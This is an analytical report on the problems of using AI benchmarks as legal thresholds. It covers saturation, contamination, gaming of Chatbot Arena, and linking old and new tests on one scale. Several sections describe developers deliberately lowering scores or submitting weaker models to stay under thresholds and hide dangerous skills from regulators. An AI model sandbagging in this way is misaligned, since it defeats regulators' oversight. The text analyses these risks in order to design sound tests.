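In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. They found that 27 were saturated and 25 were not, and that 60% of the unsaturated ones dated from 2025. Ten of the unsaturated benchmarks were from before 2025, out of at most 37 that old, so more than a quarter were still unsaturated. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models had surpassed nearly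 all the benchmarks from before 2025. The sample also depends on which results the companies chose to publish, and companies tend to stop reporting results on a benchmark once scores are high.

A fixed cut-off such as 80% takes no account of whether the best models can still be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure that directly for 60 language benchmarks. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

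Saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the top five are almost level and close to 0 when they are far apart. With a cut-off of 0.7, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark still works, and a law that gave each one a fixed term would keep some too long and discard others too soon.

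The index would be difficult to use in a law. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of tasks, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, a best score of 80.9% and a fifth-best score of 75.9%, their method gives an index of 0.85, which counts as saturated. With the actual number of tasks, the index is 0.02, well below the cut-off. This choice put more than 80% of the 60 benchmarks in a different one of the study's five categories, though it left their ranking much the same. The index can also be high when all the leading models do equally badly, a different problem that may disappear when a better kind of model comes along.

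Two of the study's other findings are relevant to how a regulator should design a test. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, though this is partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as tasks are added. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four, too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help.

None of these studies follows a large set of benchmarks from release to saturation, so they give no typical lifetime in months. Epoch AI puts it at one to three years. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) cites SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019 on which models passed human performance within eighteen months. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and finds that different benchmarks reached saturation, which it sets at 90%, at different times. A law that used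 several benchmarks would therefore rarely need to replace all of them at once, but it would often need to replace one.

A benchmark's useful lifetime also depends on what the law uses it for. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, distinguishes between how long a test stays difficult and how long it can separate models. It uses questions that were borderline for the models available on August 24, 2026. The questions stayed borderline for about six weeks, but in October the scores of 108 models still spanned 91 percentage points.

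A fixed legal threshold can still work after the top scores saturate. If a law covered every model that solved at least half of SWE-bench Verified, it would cover the leaders whether they scored 81% or 94%. A relative threshold, like the one in the EU proposal, has to distinguish the most advanced models from the rest, so it stops working once their scores bunch together. Contamination is a problem for both kinds of threshold.

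### Detecting contamination

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the results. If a model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the new ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones before. It is hard to make the two sets equally difficult, but testers can check this with older models that finished training before the public set appeared, since these should score about the same on both. The method misses a model that has practised on thousands of similar questions, because its scores on both sets will be inflated. The new questions may also become contaminated soon after a company has had access to them.

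To check whether a model has memorized the answers to software tasks, a tester can withhold part of the problem report and ask which file needs changing. A model that does much better on the benchmark's projects than on less familiar ones has probably memorized the repairs, though its training may just have covered the famous projects more thoroughly.

An easier method is to compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data was collected. If a company stopped collecting data in March, its model can't have learned the answer to a question written in June. A sharp drop in scores on the later questions suggests contamination on the earlier ones. But an outsider usually has to trust the company about the date, and later rounds of training may include newer material. A new question may also be an old one in different words, or may just be harder.

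OpenAI asked models to recite the test, which gives the most vivid evidence that a model saw it in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite similar work in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions unusually well. However, a model can benefit from an answer it can't quote, and a developer could train a model not to recite, so a failure to find recall proves little. Benchmark makers sometimes add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and leave it out of their training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it.

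No method reliably measures how many points contamination added to a score, and a legal dispute would depend on that figure. Under a benchmark trigger, a company whose model scored just above the threshold would have a reason to prove that the model was contaminated, and it would hold the best evidence, its training data. A regulator could accept this argument only if the company also submitted results on fresh questions. If a reference model were contaminated instead, its inflated score would set the threshold too high, and equally capable models with cleaner training data would escape the duties.

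### Benchmarks that keep adding tasks

Some benchmarks try to avoid contamination by continually adding tasks. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ended. LiveBench periodically replaces questions in several subjects, partly with ones based on recent material. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, but their study can't show how much these help because they treat each benchmark's properties as fixed, even for the two live benchmarks in their sample.

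Each new batch of questions may be harder or easier than the last, so a law with a fixed threshold can treat equally capable models differently. If the threshold is 60%, a model that scores 62% on the spring questions comes under the law, while an equally capable competitor that scores 57% on a harder autumn set does not. Rerunning the reference model on each edition would help. The regulator could also keep some questions from one edition to the next, but those questions are the most exposed to contamination.

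Fresh questions are also scarce. If a model's true success rate is 60%, a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a test of only the 50 newest. Restricting the test to recent questions reduces contamination but makes the result depend more on luck. The regulator could wait for more questions to accumulate, but by then newer models may have trained on the early ones.

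Programming contests produce a steady supply of new problems with tested answers, but there is no comparable supply for long engineering projects or for the laboratory skills involved in making a weapon. Continual updates therefore work better for a general capability score than for a test of specific dangers.

### Lifetimes and the time it takes to change a rule

A benchmark has usually used up much of its life before lawmakers can adopt it, so a regulator has less than the full eighteen months to work with. The EU proposal calls for benchmarks that the field already accepts, and SWE-bench Verified was fourteen months old when the proposal came out.

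If the Commission had adopted a delegated act naming the benchmark that day, Parliament and the Council would have had until mid-January 2026 to object, or until mid-April with an extension. The rule would have taken effect about six weeks before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark or, with the extension, about seven weeks after.

California would be slower still, because if legislators acted in 2027 on the technology department's first report, an ordinary bill would take effect on January 1, 2028. By then, a benchmark that was new when the department recommended it would be a year old. The leading score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

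The six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would match these lifetimes much more closely. The first update would have been due in April 2026, leaving the regulator with a discredited benchmark for about seven weeks. Whichever agency chose the benchmarks would also need the power to suspend one as soon as an audit found serious faults, even if no replacement was ready. Otherwise it would have to choose between enforcing a test it knew was broken and adopting a replacement like SWE-Bench Pro before anyone had checked it.

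## Chatbot Arena and the incentive to game a score

SWE-bench Verified could become unreliable without anyone cheating, because its tasks and answers were already on the internet. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, has no fixed set of questions to leak. Companies still found ways to raise their scores on it, and a legal trigger would give some of them reasons to use the same methods to lower their scores.

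### How votes become a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and gets answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The site opened in spring 2023 and has since changed its name to LMArena and then Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and LMArena (2025) reported more than three million in May 2025.

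Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. It gives each model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

Probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Ignoring ties, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one 10 points ahead about 51%.

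Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions. The scores therefore have no ceiling and no fixed meaning. How capable a model must be to reach a legal threshold of 1,400 points would depend on which other models were on the site, what people asked and what they liked. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes to argue that people's standards have risen. Rising standards matter less when voters only pick the better of two answers, but people's idea of a better answer can change too.

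### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version of Maverick that people could download was a different model. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers found in Meta's documentation that the version Meta entered was "optimized for conversationality."

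Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and often contained emoticons. The experimental version fell from second place to fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting. The operators then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

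A drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in ability. The Decoder points out that many of the scores were close together, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models then tracked on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so a company can gain places by making its model's answers more pleasant to read.

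The operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They promised to tighten their rules, which had not explicitly forbidden what Meta did. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

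### Private tests and unequal data

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

To find out what companies were testing in private, they also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, using prompts that asked the anonymous models to name their developer. On the main leaderboard, the responses attributed 27 models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. A company could see how all its variants performed and publish only the score of the one it chose to release.

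A company that tests more models also gets more data, because the site sends it the questions its models answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that 19.2% of this data went to Google, 20.4% to OpenAI, and 29.7% to 83 open-weight models combined. Because 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, a company with one month's questions can partly prepare for the next month's.

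To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model's scores, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the amount of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers, and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
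|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to do well on Arena-style questions without making it more capable in general. The result doesn't show how many points the model would have gained on Arena itself, where people judge the answers.

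The operators also stop using older models. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from the contests, although the official list of retired models named only 47. Singh and colleagues simulated a contest among four models in which the mix of questions changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point completely changed the final ranking. A law that used an old model as its reference would have to require that the model stay in the contests, or its score would reflect questions that people no longer asked.

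### The best of many tries

Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. The copies will get slightly different scores, because they meet different voters and opponents. By the formula that Singh and colleagues use, the standard deviation of this random error is 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000, the minimum under Arena's current rules. If the company publishes only the highest score, it can expect these results:

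| Copies tested | Best score, 3,000 votes each | Best score, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,204 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,210 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,213 | 1,222 |
| 50 | 1,214 | 1,225 |

The model is equally good in every row.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. That is true, but a company allowed to choose the higher score benefits even if the difference is due to chance.

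Real variants also differ in quality, which raises the best score further. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 50 would score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other four would be luck.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 points, which is why LMArena rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena calculates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says that even this gain disappears as new votes come in. The two sides disagree less about the statistics than about whether picking the variant that voters actually prefer is gaming. LMArena thinks that helping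 companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

### The reply and the new rules

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more models because they developed more. It objected, fairly, that the training experiment had used ArenaHard and an AI judge instead of the site's voters. A dispute over open models' share of the contests seems to be mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9%, and the published paper's figures give 38.6% when fully open-source models are counted with open-weight ones.

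LMArena then changed several rules. From May 2025, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena marked the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard.

By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena treated every score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes came in, however many variants the company had tried. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

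Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit how many a company could test at once, perhaps to three. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither measure. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

### Selection, fitting and substitution

People use the word "gaming" for three practices that need different remedies:

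- Selection means testing many times and reporting only the best result. A tester can prevent it by counting every result, or by testing the chosen model again.
- Fitting means training a model for the test, so that its score rises more than its general ability. Held-out tasks help, as do comparisons with other benchmarks.
- Substitution means testing one model and selling another. The tester can prevent it by obtaining the model in the same way as customers do.

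Meta's Llama 4 entry seems to have involved selection, substitution and fitting. Arena's demand for fresh votes mainly addresses selection, and its written confirmation addresses substitution. Neither does much about fitting. Fitting is also the hardest of the three to forbid, because a company may train its model on the questions people ask simply to make a better product.

### When the reward is for a low score

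Developers benefit from the highest possible score on a leaderboard, but a legal trigger gives them a reason to score just below the threshold. They can make a model score below its true ability, and all three kinds of gaming can also be used to lower a score.

If the legal threshold is 1,400 and a model's true score is 1,410, a single test with 3,000 votes will put the model below the threshold about 6% of the time. If the company can test 27 copies and submit the lowest score, the chance of that rises to about 80%. A regulator could prevent this kind of selection by requiring companies to register each test in advance and averaging all the results.

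A company could keep its model under a benchmark threshold by concentrating on abilities that the test doesn't measure, much as chipmakers have designed products to stay just under export limits. This need not involve deception, and a regulator could hardly order a company to make its model better at the test. The best protection is probably a broad set of tests, so that a model that scores poorly on all of them really is less capable.

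With substitution, a company would submit a weaker model than the one it sells, much as some carmakers have cheated on legally required emissions tests. This would be harder to discover than what Meta did. Users noticed the problem with Llama 4 because the model they received was worse than they expected from its score. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on", the independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge. Customers who received a model that was better than its official score would have no reason to complain. Competitors that had to comply with the law would have a reason, but they could prove the substitution only if they could run the official test.

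A threshold would also put pressure on different companies. Every company has a reason to gain points on a leaderboard, but a threshold matters most to those slightly above it. The model with a true score of 1,410 would have to lose just over ten points to fall below the threshold. It would then win about 48.5% of its contests against an equally good opponent instead of 50%, a difference hardly any customer would notice.

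An open vote is also weak as a legal test because outsiders can influence the result. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that users can work out which anonymous model they are talking to and manipulate the ranking with little effort. If legal duties depended on the score, a company's supporters could vote against its model to keep it under the threshold, and competitors could vote for it to push it over.

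### Does reputation keep scores honest?

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation deters low scores. Their argument is strongest when customers and the regulator see the same result from the same test, because a developer that lowered its only public score to avoid the law would look worse to everyone. Companies clearly care about their Arena scores, since Meta tested dozens of variants and put the result in its launch announcement.

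For a successful product, that could cost more than complying. If the legal duties cost $5 million a year and the model earns $1 billion, losing 0.5% of sales would cancel out the saving.

But the damage from losing a few points depends on where the threshold is. In another of the Cohere experiments, nine models ranked between two variants that scored 1059 and 1097, or about one for every four points. A model that lost ten points there would drop two or three places, which matters much less than losing first place. Reputation would therefore protect a threshold near the top of the ranking better than one in the crowded middle.

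To stop companies from advertising one score and reporting a lower one, a law could count the highest score published by the company or an independent tester. But the highest of many scores is partly luck, and this rule would give companies a reason to publish less. A safer rule would let the regulator retest a model when its published score is high.

A developer's concern for its reputation does little to discourage low scores on tests of dangerous skills. People don't choose a chatbot for its ability to help make a pathogen, so a low score on such a test doesn't hurt sales and may even make the model look safer. A low score can then serve both the developer's commercial interest and its interest in avoiding the law. Hacking is a partial exception, since security companies will pay for a model that finds software flaws. A company that keeps a model for internal use has no customers to impress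 with any score.

A company might still worry about its reputation for honesty. The Llama 4 episode embarrassed Meta, but it came to light within days largely because Meta's own documentation mentioned the special version. A company hiding a model's abilities from a regulator would not document what it was doing, so its fear of exposure would depend on how likely the regulator was to find out. To detect hidden dangerous skills, the regulator therefore has to run the tests itself, on the same model that the company's customers or staff use.

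## Putting scores from old and new benchmarks on one scale

A regulator that runs its own tests still has to replace them when they stop being useful, and a threshold set on the old test can't simply be applied to the new one. Tests can need replacing quickly. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that it dropped MMLU-Pro in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. Both are among the four benchmarks in the EU proposal's worked example. Artificial Analysis (2026) considered GPQA Diamond saturated. GPT-4o, the reference model in the EU example, scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond. If a harder science test replaced it, the regulator would have to decide what score on the new test should bring a model under the law.

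The simplest way to set the legal threshold on the new test is to run GPT-4o on it and use its score. But its developer may have withdrawn it by then, and one model can be unusually good or bad at a particular test. It may also score close to zero. If it answered two questions out of 100 correctly, one more lucky guess would raise the threshold by half. Linking, a statistical alternative, uses the results of many models to place scores from both tests on one scale.

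### A scale for models and tests

Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from dozens of AI benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the paper. However, Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as independent, and the code is public.

Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is the logistic function of a(C − D):

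Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% for much more capable models and 0% for much less capable ones. The formula has the same form as Arena's, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty.

Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them by finding the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity.

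This works only if some models have been run on both tests. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on the old test has a capability of 2. If it scores 27% on the new one, its capability is 1 below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. If the new test's slope were also unknown, the regulator would need at least two such models. Without any shared models, the regulator could add 10 to the new test's difficulty and to the capability of every model run on it, and all the predictions would stay the same.

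Anthropic has this problem with its internal version of the index, which it calculates from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of an Anthropic system card.

Even with plenty of shared models, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. The live index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a year's progress is very roughly 15 points.

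A benchmark's slope affects both how precise a threshold is and how long it lasts. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A small difference in capability therefore changes the score more on ARC-AGI. But if the best models gain 15 points a year, they would go from 20% to 80% in under a year on ARC-AGI and in more than two years on WeirdML.

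### What an error does to the threshold

Suppose a law covers every model at least as capable as a reference model with C = 1. The reference model scores 73% on the old test, which has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The new test has the same slope but a difficulty of 3, so the reference model should score 12% on it, and that becomes the new threshold.

The regulator has to estimate that difficulty, though, and an error of 0.5 changes the result considerably:

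| Estimated difficulty | New threshold | Capability a model actually needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18% | 1.5 |
| 3 (correct) | 12% | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | 8% | 0.5 |

A model with a capability of 1.3 should be covered by the law because it is more capable than the reference model. It would score about 15% on the new test, so it would be exempt if the threshold were 18%. A model with a capability of 0.7 should be exempt, but it would score about 9% and be covered if the threshold were 8%.

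On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, 0.5 is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1, or eleven months of progress at the frontier.

The errors may also be systematic. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A regulator that made the same mistake would set the threshold too low and cover some weaker models. It would then have to stop covering them once better models had taken the test and the difficulty estimate fell.

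The best time to introduce a replacement test and link it to the old one is before the old one saturates, while the leading models still fail a fair share of its questions. With a slope of 1, the difference between scoring 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, but the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.7, more than a year's progress. If the regulator waits until every leading model scores 98%, a couple of faulty questions could move the new threshold a long way. Epoch AI takes a similar precaution by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for things like guessing.

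### How well the index fits

The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the method can work with many results missing. The average R², the share of variation the predictions explain, is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a good fit for a simple formula, but a company just above a legal threshold would point out that it leaves 19% to 29% of the variation unexplained.

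Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have none because they define the scale. Each interval should contain the model's true value with 90% probability if the statistical assumptions are right. The abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are no better known than those of other models, but the uncertainty about them appears in the other models' intervals.

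A model's interval is wider when the available tests are too easy for it. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The blogger datamager proposes always keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, and replacing any test likely to saturate within six months. A regulator could adopt both rules.

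A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever new results arrive. Epoch AI expects these changes to be slight and says it may also revisit the two models that define the scale. That is reasonable for research, but under a law with a threshold of 140, a company whose model had scored 139.8 could acquire legal duties because another company's model was tested. The law would have to refer to a dated edition of the scale and specify when a new edition could change a model's status.

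### METR's new task suite

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). By their formula, the error of 0.5 in the example above corresponds to a sixfold difference in time horizon.

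In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists old and new results for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
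| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A law with a two-hour threshold would have begun to cover o3 after the revision, although the model had not changed. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error. But o3's old margin ran from 48 to 165 minutes, so the old result could not have shown whether o3 was above or below two hours.

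The seven models stayed in the same order, so a law that covered every model at least as good as o3 would have covered the same models in this group before and after the revision. This is a strong argument for defining the threshold by a reference model instead of a number of minutes.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A law that relies on a reference model should require the model's developer to keep an unchanged copy available to the regulator.

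METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. Written criteria would help a regulator avoid such a shift, or at least defend its choice of tasks in court.

The calculations can change too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 1% cut would have put o3 back below two hours. According to the post, results become more sensitive to modelling choices as the suite saturates, so disputes over the formula would be most likely when the regulator most needed a new test.

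### Artificial Analysis's version 5

Artificial Analysis changes its Intelligence Index much more often. It released nine versions between January and November 2026, some of them minor, even though it held back updates for a time to keep the index stable during major model launches. The index is a weighted average, and Artificial Analysis does not adjust a new version's scores to match the old version's scale.

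Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on October 27, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three others. One upgrade shows why scores fell. CritPt v2, a physics test, has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt, so the index now uses only the other 40. A model that solves all 30 of the dropped questions and half of the remaining 40 would score 71% on the full test but 50% on the version in the index.

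In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. In the autumn, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, led version 5 with 58. A law with a threshold of 60 would have covered the top-scoring model in August but no model in the autumn.

A relative threshold would also have failed. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. If the law had covered every model within 10 points of the leader, the change of version would have exempted the open-weight model.

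Older models don't always receive a new score. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model designs lists version 4.3.2 and version 5 results separately and marks some models as having no version 5 result. A regulator that switched versions would have to retest those models or decide their status some other way.

Artificial Analysis seems to have recognised the problem, because it launched a second measure, the Progress Index, on the same day. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate based on item response theory, which was developed in educational testing to compare candidates who sat different exams and which Epoch AI also uses. The company uses the Progress Index for charts that track a fixed level of capability over time, such as how the cost of reaching it has fallen, and the Intelligence Index to compare current models. A legal threshold that is meant to last needs something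 like the Progress Index. The makers of some computer-hardware tests forbid comparisons between versions, but a regulator with a continuing threshold has to make them.

### Whether one number is enough

Linking assumes that a single ability explains most of the differences between models, and there is good evidence for this. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different fields agreed almost as well (0.68) as those from the same field (0.79).

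Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. If a regulator linked a new programming test mainly through Claude models, the test would look easier than it is for most models. The threshold would then be set too high, and some other companies' models would escape the duties. Using models from several developers would reduce this error.

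A less obvious problem is that contamination in a linking model's score can lower the threshold even when the reference model's own score is clean. The earlier model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If it has memorised some of the old answers and scores 95% on the old test, the regulator will overestimate its capability as 2.9, conclude from the 27% that the new test has a difficulty of 3.9, and set the threshold at 5% instead of 12%. The seven extra points in one model's score would lower the threshold by the equivalent of more than a year and a half of frontier progress.

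Checking whether the ranking stays the same won't reveal such errors. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar capability scale to estimate how quickly AI prices are falling after adjusting for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, against a main estimate of 0.73. Linking depends on those distances, so a regulator should recalculate the threshold without the suspect tests and see how far it moves.

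The third assumption is that testers draw out a model's ability equally well on both tests. When METR switched testing software but kept the old tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this was chance, but METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old software. Reasoning effort can matter even more. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. If the linking models took the old test at low effort and the new one at high effort, the new test would look too easy and the threshold would be too high. Epoch AI's index is vulnerable to this error because many of its results come from outside sources that tested models differently.

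### Models that are dangerous in one field

Even a good general index can miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. Suppose a law averages scores from ten tests and sets the threshold at 60%. A model that scores 95% on the virology test and 50% on each of the other nine averages 54.5% and is exempt, although it may be the most dangerous model on the market. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable in their field.

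*Domain-specific ECI* reports that Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to create a separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a score on the Cyber ECI but none on the general index. Under a law that used only the general index, the regulator would have had no score for that model.

The two kinds of index can also give different impressions of the same model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, scores 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, far below the leader's 58. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it is only six to seven months behind the best closed models on the Cyber ECI. Points and months aren't directly comparable, but an official who saw only the 32 would have little reason to check whether the model could help hackers.

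A law could add separate thresholds for the fields that worry legislators most, such as hacking and biology. The Cyber ECI can't yet provide the hacking threshold, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If all models became much better at hacking while improving slowly at everything else, it would understate the change. A hacking threshold would need its own scale, fixed by cybersecurity tests.

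### Fixing the level and changing the tests

Linking would let legislators fix a level of capability in the statute and leave the choice of tests to an agency. The law might cover any model at least as capable as a named group of reference models. The agency would then replace tests as they stopped being useful and publish the equivalent threshold on each new one. Developers would know that a new test wasn't meant to make the law stricter or looser, and legislators wouldn't have to vote on every update.

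A group of reference models would be better than a single one, because an oddity in one model would have less effect. A group would also be better than a number on a scale, because the number depends on the formula. *General capability*, a critical essay, points out that Epoch AI's index shows steady progress while METR's time horizons show explosive growth. A legal threshold of "150 points" would look like a fixed quantity but would depend on Epoch AI's statistical choices.

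Errors can accumulate if the agency links each test only to the one before it. If each replacement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.25 units, the combined error after four replacements has a standard deviation of 0.5 units. If the agency replaces the test every six months, the threshold could easily drift by nearly a year's progress within two years. The agency can limit this drift by running the original reference models on every new test as long as they score well above zero, and only then switching to a chain of newer models.

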